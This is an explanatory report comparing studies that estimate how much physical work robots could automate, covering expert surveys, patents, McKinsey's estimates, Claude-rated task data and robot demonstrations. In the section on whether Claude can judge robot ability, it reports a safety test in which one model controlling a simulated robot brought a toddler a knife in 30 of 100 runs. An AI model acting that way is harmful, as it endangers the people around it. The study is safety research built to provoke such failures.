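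The model was also only slightly more accurate than giving every activity the average score. Its predictions fell within half a point of the experts' combined score for 64.5% of activities, compared with 57.5% using the average. One likely reason is that Duckworth and colleagues described each task by the skills, knowledge and abilities of the occupation it belongs to, so the model had almost no information to distinguish a bricklayer's measuring from the same bricklayer's cutting. Duckworth and colleagues found that the model often scored work that depends on dexterous physical action too highly. For example, it gave "connect electrical components or equipment" 2.69, while the experts gave it 1.0.

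Surveys of this kind also go out of date. In 2019, programming was one of the three characteristics that lowered a task's score the most, a result that now seems outdated. Duckworth and colleagues remarked at the time that their respondents were either relatively safe from automation or mistaken in thinking so.

### Matching patents to task descriptions

In a 2019 paper, Michael Webb used patents instead of opinions. He compared their wording with O*NET's task statements and gave a task a high score if the patents often described the same activity. He did this separately for robots, software and AI, and combined the task scores into a score for each occupation.

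Patents are public and dated, and nobody wrote them to support a theory about jobs. But an inventor can patent a machine that never works outside a workshop, and text matching can find an activity only if the task statement names it. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, point out that robot patents mostly reflect the machines of past decades, which repeated programmed movements in factories. Webb's measure is therefore more useful for studying how those robots affected employment than for judging newer robots that learn from data.

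### McKinsey's estimates

The consultancy McKinsey has published its own estimates for about a decade. For *Four fundamentals of workplace automation*, its analysts split American work into about 2,000 activities and judged what level of each of 18 capabilities every activity needed. They compared these levels with what leading technology could achieve, adjusting the required level for jobs in unpredictable settings. Kane's (2017) McKinsey presentation, *A future that works*, lists four of the capabilities as physical: fine motor skills, gross motor skills, navigation and mobility.

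Adjusting for unpredictable settings makes a large difference to the estimates. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2016), McKinsey estimated that technology could automate 78% of the time spent on physical work in predictable environments, such as factories and commercial kitchens, but only 25% in unpredictable ones, such as building sites and farms. The movements may be much the same in both, but a worker on a building site has to find a board before lifting it, perhaps under other materials and in the rain.

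McKinsey's newest estimate for the United States is in Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*. It puts the share of US work hours that existing technology could automate at 57%, and many people have quoted this as a figure about robots. Most of it concerns software:

| Share of US work hours | Machines could do | Only people could do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-physical work | 44% | 21% | 65% |
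| Physical work | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| All work | 57% | 43% | 100% |

Robots account for 13 of the 57 percentage points, or 37% of physical hours. *Agents, robots, and us* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of ten European countries, estimates nearly the same split, with 44% of hours for software agents and 14% for robots.

Yee and colleagues count technology that developers have shown only in a laboratory, and they use "robot" for any machine that automates physical work. Both choices should raise their robot figure, but it is still 21 points below Anthropic's 34% of all hours. Applying Anthropic's rate of 74% to the 35% of hours that McKinsey counts as physical would give 26%, so the definition of physical work explains about 8 points of the gap. The rest comes from the scoring. McKinsey requires technology to match the human proficiency a task calls for, and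 Yee and colleagues think most physical work needs dexterity and awareness of surroundings that machines can't yet reproduce reliably.

The new figure is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's earlier rates. If robots could still do 78% of predictable physical work and 25% of unpredictable work, an overall rate of 37% would mean that less than a quarter of physical work was predictable. That seems low for a country with so many warehouses, factories and fast-food kitchens. McKinsey may have become stricter in judging what robots can do, or it may have changed what it counts as physical. The 2025 glossary classes navigation as a cognitive capability, while Kane listed it as a physical one.

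McKinsey sells advice to companies that are deciding whether to automate, though it says its partners fund this research and no client commissioned it. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't easily check the expert judgements behind the numbers. Duckworth and colleagues complained in 2019 that McKinsey's approach was unclear and relied on an unknown number of industry experts who were unfamiliar with the frontier of the technology. The 57% figure comes from the more cautious of two scenarios based on expert estimates, and the other gives 65%.

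### Scoring abilities instead of tasks

Sartor and colleagues at MIT and New York University built their index by scoring abilities rather than tasks. They measured how closely each of O*NET's 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity and depth perception, is related to what robots are meant to do.

The researchers first made a list of robot capabilities. They used Google's Gemini, a language model, to extract the categories used in 78 academic, industry and government documents, then merged these into 16 capabilities. The list includes grasping and handling, movement over ground, tactile and force sensing, and physical collaboration with people.

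Sartor and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rate all 832 pairings of 16 capabilities with 52 abilities, from 0 for no functional connection to 4 for a direct and central one. The model rated each pair five times each as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers averaged the 20 ratings and divided by four to get a score between 0 and 1. Dexterous in-hand manipulation paired with manual dexterity scored 1, and flying or swimming paired with written comprehension scored 0.

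The next step is to add up the 16 scores for each ability:

$$R_a = \sum_{c=1}^{16} X_{ca}$$

Here $X_{ca}$ is the score for capability $c$ and ability $a$. The highest total is 11.75, for spatial orientation, which means knowing where one is in relation to other things. Manual dexterity has 7.00, stamina 2.08 and written expression 0.31. An occupation's raw exposure is the average of these totals, weighted by how much the job needs each ability:

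$$E_o = \frac{\sum_a R_a\, w_{oa}}{\sum_a w_{oa}}, \qquad w_{oa} = \frac{IM_{oa}}{5} \times \frac{LV_{oa}}{7}$$

$IM_{oa}$ is O*NET's rating, out of 5, of how important ability $a$ is in occupation $o$, and $LV_{oa}$ is the level of that ability the job requires, out of 7.

Suppose a packing job needs only two abilities. Manual dexterity has an importance of 4 and a level of 3.5, so its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Written expression has an importance of 2 and a level of 1.75, so its weight is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The raw exposure is (7.00 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.10) / 0.50 = 5.66. A clerical job with the two weights swapped would score 1.65.

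Finally, Sartor and colleagues subtract the average across all 774 occupations and divide by the standard deviation, so that an average occupation scores 0. Scores range from −2.38 to 2.11. The five most exposed occupations are pile-driver operators, sewing machine operators, hand sewers, logging equipment operators, and pressers of textiles and garments. Truck drivers and airline pilots are also in the top 20. Of the 20 least exposed, 18 are college teachers of various subjects, and the other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sales workers. College teachers of foreign languages and literature score lowest.

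In the formula, a high O*NET rating for manual dexterity raises a job's exposure, because roboticists are working on manipulation. Frey and Osborne counted the same rating against automation in their study, because robots were clumsy.

Exposure is highest in low-paid jobs that require little schooling. Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations into 20 equal groups by pay, and separately by education and by how important creative abilities are to the job.

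| Occupations sorted by | Average exposure, lowest group | Average exposure, highest group | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | 0.23 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
| Required education | 0.85 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Creative abilities | 1.29 | −1.07 | −0.85 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The pattern for wages is the weakest of the three, and pilots are an obvious exception.

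### How much do the language model's scores matter?

Sartor and colleagues tested the index by having another model, Qwen3-14B, rate the same 832 pairs. The correlation between the two models was 0.81 for individual pairs and 0.98 for the occupation scores built from them. They also asked seven people to rate 50 of the pairs. The people's average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.76, though the people gave higher ratings for 82% of the pairs. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that seven raters are too few for firm conclusions.

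A cruder test in the paper's appendix weakens the support from the 0.98 figure, because it suggests that almost any sensible ratings would have produced a similar list. Sartor and colleagues replaced the language model's scores with a 1 for every physical and psychomotor ability and a 0 for every other ability. The rank correlation between this simple version and the full index is 0.93. Most of the ranking therefore comes from O*NET's description of which jobs are physical, and two language models can easily agree on that.

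The same result means that the wage and education patterns largely restate the known fact that physical jobs tend to pay less and require less schooling. It also helps to explain why the index has a rank correlation of 0.79 with Webb's patent scores and 0.78 with Anthropic's task-by-task count, even though the three methods have little in common. The language model's scores make the most difference for unusual jobs. They move pilots and air traffic controllers up the index, because robots also need to track their own location, and move dancers and fitness trainers down, because few robot capabilities relate closely to stamina.

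The choice of capabilities also affects the ranking of occupations somewhat. Removing any one of the 16 shifts occupations by at most 2.5 percentile points on average, but removing all four manipulation capabilities shifts them by an average of 11.6 points. Manipulation has a large effect partly because the list divides it into four capabilities, while reasoning and planning is a single entry. When Sartor and colleagues gave each broad area equal weight, movement mattered almost as much as manipulation.

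Adding up the capabilities also fails to represent tasks that need several at once, as the researchers themselves point out. A robot that can see a shelf and drive to it but can't pick up a tin can't restock the shelf, yet seeing and driving still raise its score.

### Why the index can rank jobs but can't give a share

It is tempting to turn such an index into a percentage of work that robots could do, but the arithmetic doesn't allow it. Suppose a more generous model had produced totals of $\alpha R_a + \beta$ instead of $R_a$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are any constants with $\alpha$ above zero. Because $E_o$ is a weighted average, every raw score would become $\alpha E_o + \beta$. The mean and standard deviation would change to match, and the final scores would be exactly the same:

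$$\frac{(\alpha E_o + \beta) - (\alpha\mu + \beta)}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{E_o - \mu}{\sigma}$$

This protects the ranking from a model that scores all tasks too high or too low, which matters because the seven people and the two models all used the scale differently. But it also removes any information about the overall level, so the index might be the same whether robots could do nearly everything or almost nothing.

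The raw scores wouldn't help either. The model was instructed to assume that the robot already had the capability and to ignore whether present-day robots could manage it, so a score of 5.66 measures resemblance, not performance. The scale also has no threshold above which a robot can do the job.

Sartor and colleagues report that 18% of workers are in industries with high exposure to robotics, but this figure isn't the share of work that robots could do. They define "high" as at least half a standard deviation above the average industry, a cut-off that stays the same however capable robots become. They call their exposure index an upper bound on where automation could affect work. The index is a reasonable guide to where to look, but it only ranks industries and has no units, so it can't set an upper limit on the percentage of work that robots could automate.

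### Why construction is at the top of one index and near the bottom of another

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He observed that tasks people find easy are often hard for computers, and the reverse. Machines beat the best chess players long before they could fold a shirt. A common explanation is that evolution refined human hands and eyes over millions of years, while mathematics is recent and most people are bad at it.

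Schaal asked four questions about each of about 19,000 O*NET tasks: how much people differ in how well they do it, how much digital training data there is, how much of the skill is tacit (hard to put into words), and whether the human brain has a natural advantage over neural networks. Schaal used three language models to score each question from 0 to 2, then averaged the four scores with equal weight and counted O*NET's core tasks double. Management, science and engineering jobs came out as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. Riggers and power-line installers were among the least exposed individual occupations.

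For Sartor and colleagues, construction is the most exposed of 22 groups. Other methods put it in between:

| Source | What the score measures | Result for construction |
|---|---|---|
| Duckworth and colleagues | Whether any existing technology could automate the tasks | 2.74 out of 4, ninth of 22 groups |
| McKinsey in 2016, as reported by Wladawsky-Berger | Share of time that technology could automate | 25%, for all unpredictable physical work |
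| Sartor and colleagues | How closely the job's abilities match robot capabilities, assuming robots have them | Highest of 22 groups |
| Schaal | How readily AI in general could learn the tasks | Among the lowest three of 10 groups |

Schaal's study and the one by Sartor and colleagues both set aside what today's machines can do, which makes their results look more contradictory than they are. A roofer, for example, climbs, balances, carries and nails. Sartor and colleagues assume that robots will be able to climb, balance and handle things, so roofing scores high because it consists largely of those tasks. Schaal asks how hard it is to get a machine to do them in the first place. It is very hard, because almost everyone can do them and few people write down how, so roofing scores low. Someone could accept both results and conclude that roofing would change a lot if robotics succeeded, but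 that it will probably be one of the later jobs to change.

Schaal's index also concerns AI in general, and its scores resemble those of a software index. Its correlation with a well-known measure of exposure to language models is 0.72, and jobs that score high on Webb's robot measure tend to score low on Schaal's index. Sartor and colleagues compared their own ranking of job groups with an index of exposure to language models and found almost the reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

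Schaal hopes that an index grounded in theory will last longer than one tied to current machines. But the score for training data may not last, because physical tasks score low on it for lack of recordings, and robotics companies are now paying people to record more. Tasks that scored high for tacit skill tended to score low on the other three measures, so the scores partly cancel out when all four are averaged. Schaal also suspects that examples in the instructions influenced the models, since one example named debugging software as a task with abundant data.

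### Can a language model draw the line?

To calculate a share of work, researchers sort O*NET's tasks into those a robot can do and those it can't, and they now usually have a language model do the sorting. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) examined how well language models make a similar decision about office work.

Lyu and Thompson used 45,796 ratings that workers had already given to AI-written answers to tasks from their own occupations. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more meant the answer was usable without edits. They then had language models score a test set of about 4,500 of the same answers, using 33 combinations of model and instructions.

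Most of these judges ranked the answers modestly better than chance. When a worker had preferred one answer to another, the median judge agreed 63% of the time and the best judge 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical program, trained on the workers' ratings and using only the words in each answer, agreed 64% of the time, and Lyu and Thompson call the judges' ranking ability "shallow".

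The judges did much worse at matching the level of the workers' scores. Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable, while the judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. Lyu and Thompson illustrate how this can happen with an imaginary paralegal who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the paralegal accepts three and the judge accepts none. Even a model whose average score was within about a tenth of a point of the workers' accepted 78.4% of the answers, because so many of its scores were close to the cut-off.

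The audit covered written answers, so it doesn't directly measure how well language models judge robots. But the ratings that Sartor and colleagues collected show a similar problem with physical abilities. GPT-OSS-20B rarely gave a 3 and rated clearly related pairs 4, while Qwen3-14B rarely gave a 4. A researcher who counted only 4s as matches would get very different totals from the two models, even though they rank occupations almost identically.

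Such a difference could affect a national figure more than anything else. Suppose two language models rank ten tasks, each taking the same amount of time, in the same order of ease for a robot. If one model classifies only the three easiest as tasks a robot could do and the other classifies the eight easiest that way, the first gives a share of 30% and the second 80%.

Human ratings can correct the overall level of the scores. After Lyu and Thompson adjusted the judges' scores to predict how often workers would accept an answer, the overall error fell to 0.1 percentage points or less. But they got an equally small error by ignoring the judges and using the average acceptance rate from a sample of workers' ratings. The equivalent for a robot score would be a sample of ordinary tasks that robots had attempted, with people who know the work deciding whether the results were good enough. With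 that sample, a researcher would hardly need the language model to estimate the national share, though the model could still help show which jobs were above or below that share.

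## How much physical work can today's robots do, task by task?

Unlike an exposure index, Anthropic's study, by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, separates the tasks that today's robots can do from those they can't. Claude, the company's own language model, judged each physical task in O*NET against existing robots, so the results add up to a share of working time. Claude's judgements imply that robots can do 34% of all work and 74% of physical work, if we count tasks that robots can do only in spaces built for them. Without those tasks, the share of physical work falls to about 24%.

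### From 19,000 ratings to one percentage

Claude rated about 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations. The study separates physical tasks from the rest and grades them by the kind of place where a robot today could do them.

Robots of any shape count, including driverless cars. Each task has its own rating, so different robots can cover different parts of one job. For example, a delivery worker drives, sorts parcels and carries them to the door. If one machine can drive and another can sort, both tasks count, even though no single robot does both.

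Sartor and colleagues describe the test as counting any task that robots demonstrated today can perform. This is stricter than their own index, which assumes robots already have every capability researchers are working on, but looser than requiring a product that an employer can buy.

According to 최, the study turns the ratings into a national share by weighting them by the time each task takes and the number of people in each occupation. The time weights have to be estimated because O*NET has no task durations. Errors in these estimates matter most when an occupation mixes tasks that are easy for a robot with tasks that are hard. If nearly all of a packer's tasks get the same rating, how the hours are divided among them makes little difference.

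### Four grades of setting

Physical tasks take up 46% of working time in the United States. The study divides them into four grades:

| Where a robot can do the task | Example | Share of all working time | Share of physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere yet | Much of the hands-on work in nursing and general repair | 12% | 26% |
| Only in a space built for robots | Work on a factory assembly line | 23% | 50% |
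| In an orderly human workplace | Carrying goods in a warehouse | 10% | 22% |
| In an unstructured setting | Driving on public roads | 1% | 2% |
| All physical work | | 46% | 100% |

Each task counts once, under the hardest setting a robot can manage. The last three grades add up to 23 + 10 + 1 = 34% of all working time, which is 74% of physical work (34 ÷ 46).

Half of all physical work is therefore in the second grade, which robots can do only after someone has arranged the surroundings for them. Without that grade, the share robots can do is 11% of all working time (10% + 1%), or 24% of physical work. If only unstructured settings count, the share is about 2% of physical work (1 ÷ 46). This last figure is rough because the 1% is rounded. The actual share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5% of working time, or about 1% to 3% of physical work.

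A researcher who wants to give partial credit for tasks that need a purpose-built space could count the second grade at half, which would bring the total to 22.5% of working time, or 49% of physical work. The right figure depends on what it will be used for. A manufacturer planning a new factory can use the 74%, since it will be designing the building anyway. A hotel that wants a robot to work in its existing rooms should use the 24%, and even that may be too high if the rooms are untidy.

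The grades also help to explain why McKinsey's estimate is so much lower than 34%. McKinsey thinks that robots could do 13% of all US work hours, close to the 11% that Anthropic's ratings give without purpose-built spaces. The similarity may be partly luck, because the two studies define physical work differently. But the gap between 13% and 34% seems to come more from different assumptions about how much help robots get from their surroundings than from different views of what robots can do.

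The top grade may contain little besides driving. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers, a little over 1% of its employees, and many more people drive buses, taxis and delivery vans. Even if they spend only part of their day at the wheel, their driving could account for most of the top grade's 1%. If so, robots can do almost no other paid work in places that nobody has tidied or adapted. Roads are also more orderly than many workplaces, with painted lanes, signs, and rules that most drivers follow.

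### Is it still the same task in a robot's cell?

The second grade is so large that the headline figure depends on whether a robot working in a special enclosure, called a cell, counts as doing the worker's task. For example, 최 reports that a robot with cameras and AI can weld, but that a welder's job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, and that automating these tasks as well would cost about five times as much as a person.

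In a car factory, a conveyor and clamps hold the parts in the same position every time. The welding robot doesn't have to find the joint, clean off rust or decide whether a gap is too wide, because other machines and people have taken care of this before the part arrives. A welder repairing a gate has to do all of it, and might call the whole job welding. If Claude scores "weld" based on the car factory, the gate repairer's hours also count as work a robot can do.

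Robots also create some work for people. If every hour of work a robot does in a cell required 15 minutes of a person's time to load parts and clear jams, the 23 points in the second grade would save only about 17 points of labour. The headline figure would then fall from 34% to 28% of working time.

A more serious difficulty is that much physical work can't be moved to a place set up for robots. A hotel can send its sheets to an industrial laundry designed around machines, and a builder can order wall panels from a factory instead of making them on site. But a leaking pipe has to be repaired where it is, and a bathroom has to be cleaned where it is. The second grade may include tasks of both kinds, though their prospects for automation are very different. It would be useful to split the 23% into work that employers could relocate and work that they couldn't.

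There is a good argument for counting at least the first kind, because employers have often automated work by rebuilding the workplace. A study in 1900 limited to the workshops of the time would have missed the assembly line, and excluding every purpose-built space would repeat that mistake. So 24% is probably too low an estimate of the work robots could eventually take over with existing technology, and 74% is too high an estimate of the work they could take over in the places where it is now done.

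### Drivers and packers, nurses and repairers

Driving and warehouse jobs are among the most exposed in Anthropic's ratings, and nursing and general repair are among the least. 최 reports that robots can do 97% of the tasks in packing, a high-scoring job. They can do little of what nurses and general repairers do, even under tightly controlled conditions, because the work calls for delicate handling or, in nursing, direct contact with patients.

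Jobs with the same exposure score can differ greatly in how ready the robots are. For example, one worker might spend 60% of the time driving on public roads, which a robot can do, and 20% on loading, which no robot can do. Another might spend 60% of the time packing, which a robot can do only in a purpose-built cell, and 20% on sealing and stacking, which no robot can do. Both jobs are 80% physical and have an exposure of 60%, but the first employer needs a driverless vehicle that can use existing roads, while the second has to rebuild part of the warehouse.

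The ranking agrees with the index by Sartor and colleagues on driving but not on repair. Their index scores occupations in standard deviations from the average, which is 0. Transport and material-moving jobs average 1.01, installation and repair jobs 0.92, and healthcare practitioners 0.06. Repair scores high because it requires grasping, tool use and moving about, which the index assumes robots can do. Anthropic assesses whether they can do these things yet. Repair work is a good candidate for change if robots improve, but today's robots can do little of it.

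Both studies find similar workers in exposed jobs. Anthropic reports that these workers are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid. Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations into 20 equal groups by the share of women in them. Average exposure was 1.11 in the group with the lowest share of women and −0.48 in the group with the highest.

Sartor and colleagues point out that the measure in Anthropic's study is tied to the robots demonstrated so far, covers only occupations, and doesn't show which robot capabilities lie behind the scores. The first limitation matters only to someone who wants to know about future robots. The second is easy to fix, since a researcher can combine occupation scores with employment figures to score an industry or a county, as Sartor and colleagues did with their own scores.

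Their third point, that the ratings don't show why robots can't do 12% of all work, is stronger. The obstacle could be weak grip, poor balance, poor vision or an inability to notice that something has gone wrong. If most of this work requires only better hands, one advance could let robots do much of it at once. Progress would be slower and harder to predict if each task required several advances.

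### Adding language models

About 80% of working time goes to tasks that are exposed to robots, language models or both, according to Anthropic. Tasks exposed to robots take up 34% of working time, so at least 46% goes to tasks exposed only to language models. The overlap is limited because the two technologies are good at different things. An earlier Anthropic study, which covered only language models, gave pruning trees and operating farm machinery as examples of work a language model can't do. A study of robots can add tasks like these.

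The remaining 20% consists of highly interpersonal work and work needing physical skills that robots lack. Physical work that no robot can do makes up 12% of working time, so it can account for at most 12 of the 20 percentage points. At least 8 points must therefore be work that isn't physical, presumably most of it interpersonal. The nonphysical part is larger if language models can help with some of the 12%, for example by suggesting to a mechanic what is wrong with an engine.

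The 80% should not be read as work that machines could take over. The scores used in the earlier Anthropic study count a task as fully exposed if a language model could help a person do it at least twice as fast. If the 80% includes such scores, it combines tasks that a robot could perform with tasks that a worker could finish sooner. Actual use was also far below what seemed possible. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks, but the study found enough automated or work-related use of Claude to cover only 33%.

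The workers exposed to the two technologies also differ in pay, gender and location. In the earlier study, the quarter of workers most exposed to language models earned 47% more than those with no exposure, and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. Sartor and colleagues find that 62% of workers in New York City are in industries with low exposure to robots, while 58% are in industries with high exposure to AI software.

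### What 2% a year adds up to

Over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't, Anthropic finds. The 2% is a share of what is left, so it isn't the same as two percentage points. Robots can't yet do 26% of physical work, and 2% of that is about half a percentage point. At two full points a year, they would finish the remainder in 13 years. At 2% of the remainder, they never quite finish:

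$$u_t = u_0 \times 0.98^t$$

Here $u_0$ is the share of physical work that robots can't do today and $u_t$ is the share they can't do after $t$ years. If the mix of jobs stays the same, the formula gives:

| Years from now | Physical work robots can't do | Physical work they can do | Share of all working time they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 74% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 79% | 36% |
| 20 | 17% | 83% | 38% |
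| 40 | 12% | 88% | 41% |

The remainder halves about every 34 years. This is slow, and in the early decades it matters less than which settings are counted.

Running the formula backwards at 2% a year suggests that robots could do none of today's physical work about 67 years ago, around 1960. The first industrial robot, Unimate, went into use at a General Motors factory in 1961, so the rate and the 74% are reasonably consistent. This is only a loose check, because a rate that rounds to 2% could be as low as 1.5% or nearly 2.5%, which would put the starting date in the 1930s or the 1970s. The rounding matters much less for predictions, since robots could do between 81% and 84% of physical work after 20 years at any rate in that range.

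The old rate may not continue. The tasks robots still can't do after 50 years may be the hardest, which would slow progress. But engineers programmed most of that period's robots one movement at a time, while newer robots learn from data, which could speed it up. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for both caution and optimism. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. But in the past year, general-purpose AI models not built for robotics have become surprisingly good at controlling robots, and one of them, Astra, has beaten leading specialised models at manipulation.

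At a faster rate, such as 10% a year, robots would become capable of half the remaining work in under seven years. No one has measured such a rate, but a 50-year average couldn't reveal a change that began in the past two years.

The 2% covers only work that robots couldn't do before, so it also leaves out what may be the most important kind of progress, the movement of tasks from purpose-built cells to ordinary workplaces. If half of the work in the second grade became possible in orderly workplaces, the headline would stay at 74% of physical work, but the share that robots could do without a purpose-built space would rise from 24% to 49%. Publishing all four grades each year would therefore be more informative about robotics over the next decade than updating only the headline.

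### Can Claude tell what a robot can do?

Anthropic makes the model that did the rating and has a commercial interest in how people see AI. That interest could bias the result in either direction, since a high share makes AI look important and a low one might make it look less threatening. The study reports both a large number for capability and a very small one for cost, which doesn't suggest an effort to steer readers one way.

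Ordinary error in the ratings is a bigger concern. Across 19,000 tasks, mistakes largely cancel out if Claude is too generous about as often as it is too strict, but not if it consistently leans one way. If a third of the work Claude placed in the second grade really belonged in the first, because no robot can do it even in a purpose-built space, the headline estimate would fall from 34% to 26% of working time, and from 74% to 57% of physical work.

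The available comparisons can't rule this out. Anthropic's task-by-task count and the index by Sartor and colleagues rank occupations in a similar order. Anthropic also finds that the jobs it rates as more exposed have had larger falls in pay and employment over the past 50 years. Both results suggest that the ranking is sensible, but they provide little evidence about the overall level, which language models got wrong when they judged office work.

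For language models, researchers can check feasibility ratings against records of use. The earlier Anthropic study found that 97% of the tasks it observed people doing with Claude had been rated feasible in an older set of ratings. A similar check for robots would list the tasks that robots already do commercially and see whether Claude rated them as possible. This would catch ratings that are too strict but not ones that are too generous, because a task that no robot does may be impossible, too expensive or untried. Finding the overly generous ratings would require having robots attempt a sample of the tasks that Claude rated as possible.

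Using another company's model would remove the conflict of interest, but probably not a bias that language models share. They learn about robots largely from what people write, and companies announce successful demonstrations more readily than failed ones, so models may overestimate what robots can do. A model can also underestimate them if its training data doesn't cover the newest machines.

A written description can also make physical work seem easier than it is. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, and controlling a robot is a different job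 from rating what one can do. But the result shows how much difficulty a written description can leave out, and an O*NET task is usually a single sentence that rarely mentions details such as a child nearby.

Demonstrations may also be misleading. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle, with editing that makes the robot look faster and more reliable than it is. The warning was published four weeks before Anthropic's study, but it applies to any rating that relies on what developers have chosen to show.

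Some ratings of what robots can do rest on much better evidence than others. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers, so both can be judged on years of operation. A video of a robot loading a dishwasher in a laboratory kitchen shows only that it worked at least once. Yet all three tasks may get the same rating.

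## How far do robot demonstrations represent ordinary physical work?

Most of what outsiders know about the newest robots comes from demonstrations, the videos and test results that developers choose to publish. Success rates are better evidence than a single video, but in both cases someone chose the tasks, objects and rooms.

### Nineteen successes or two

In September 2026, people began connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, to robot arms. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives results for two tasks, each attempted 20 times. Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice. A developer could accurately report either result alone, and readers would think the robot works 95% or 10% of the time, depending on which task was reported.

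Real jobs involve both easy placing and tight fitting. If nine in ten movements in a job were like placing the block and the rest were like fitting the puzzle piece, the average success rate would be 86.5%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 18.5%. The test doesn't measure how often a packer or an electrician makes each kind of movement.

Developers also choose which attempt to show. A video needs only one success, and a robot that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The most popular Astra video showed an arm costing about $150 painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), the painting became that good after five iterations. Repeated attempts are a reasonable way to make a painting, but a robot icing wedding cakes would have to get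 it right the first time.

Challenges set by outsiders avoid part of this problem. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as using a key and hanging up a shirt. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson said he had expected the hardest ones to take a year or more.

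Holson looked for tasks that robots couldn't do yet but that someone would soon manage, so his list isn't a random sample of housework either. It was bound to include many tasks near the limit of what robots could do. A challenge could also count as completed even if the robot often failed at it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, put the average success rate on Physical Intelligence's versions of the challenges at about 52%.

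### What a viewer needs to know

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. A robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 scores 96%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 80% to almost 100%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the plausible range narrows to about 95% to 97%.

A demonstration can make a robot look faster than it is. Rivière and Denain found that developers often speed up videos of robots tidying bedrooms, by as much as ten times. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) paused the simulation while a language model decided on each movement of a legged robot. Controlling such a robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but current models manage one every few seconds. The researchers wanted to find out how well the models could do if they were fast enough, so the scores don't describe a robot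 that anyone could use today.

People may be helping the robots in demonstrations. The clearest case is teleoperation, where a person controls the robot from a distance. Rivière and Denain doubt that 1X's humanoid Neo was working on its own when it watered plants for a demonstration. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but it acknowledges that people had to take over remotely in many unusual situations. People can also help by giving hints. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly until someone added an instruction to hold it by the handles, which a kitchen worker would do without being told.

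Between a robot's attempts at a task, somebody usually has to put the objects back where they started. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* lists this among the reasons tests on real robots are more expensive than tests of chatbots. Resetting the objects also makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary work. A robot that knocks over a shampoo bottle in a hotel bathroom has to carry on with shampoo on the floor, but in a laboratory it gets a fresh bottle for its next attempt.

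The hardest thing to judge from a video is transfer, a robot's ability to do a learned task with new objects or in new places without retraining. Developers typically train a robot by having a person teleoperate it through the task hundreds of times. If they film it in the same room with the same socks, viewers can't tell how much the robot depends on that room and those socks. Holson thinks that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make Physical Intelligence's robot fail. He also thinks that each step towards more general ability takes about ten times as much data.

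Success at one kind of transfer doesn't guarantee success at others. Physical Intelligence has shown a robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never been in. Rivière and Denain point out that a new kitchen may still be easier for a robot to handle than a familiar one in a different state, such as with a nearly full dishwasher or dried food on a plate. They found no tests of those variations, and they advise that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed."

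### Epoch AI's fourteen tasks

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and gave each one of five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled surroundings.
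- **Pilot deployment:** robots do it for real, in a few places or under restrictions.
- **Production deployment:** robots do it commercially and have proved their economic value.

The assessment covered the best-performing robot at each task, whatever its shape, but excluded machines that repeat scripted movements, which leaves out most factory robots. The results below are as of February 2026.

| Task | Grade | Reported success | Speed |
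|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up items of varying weight and fragility in a warehouse | Production | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to human; faster for heavy boxes |
| Inspect and navigate underwater | Production | No official figure | Not compared with people |
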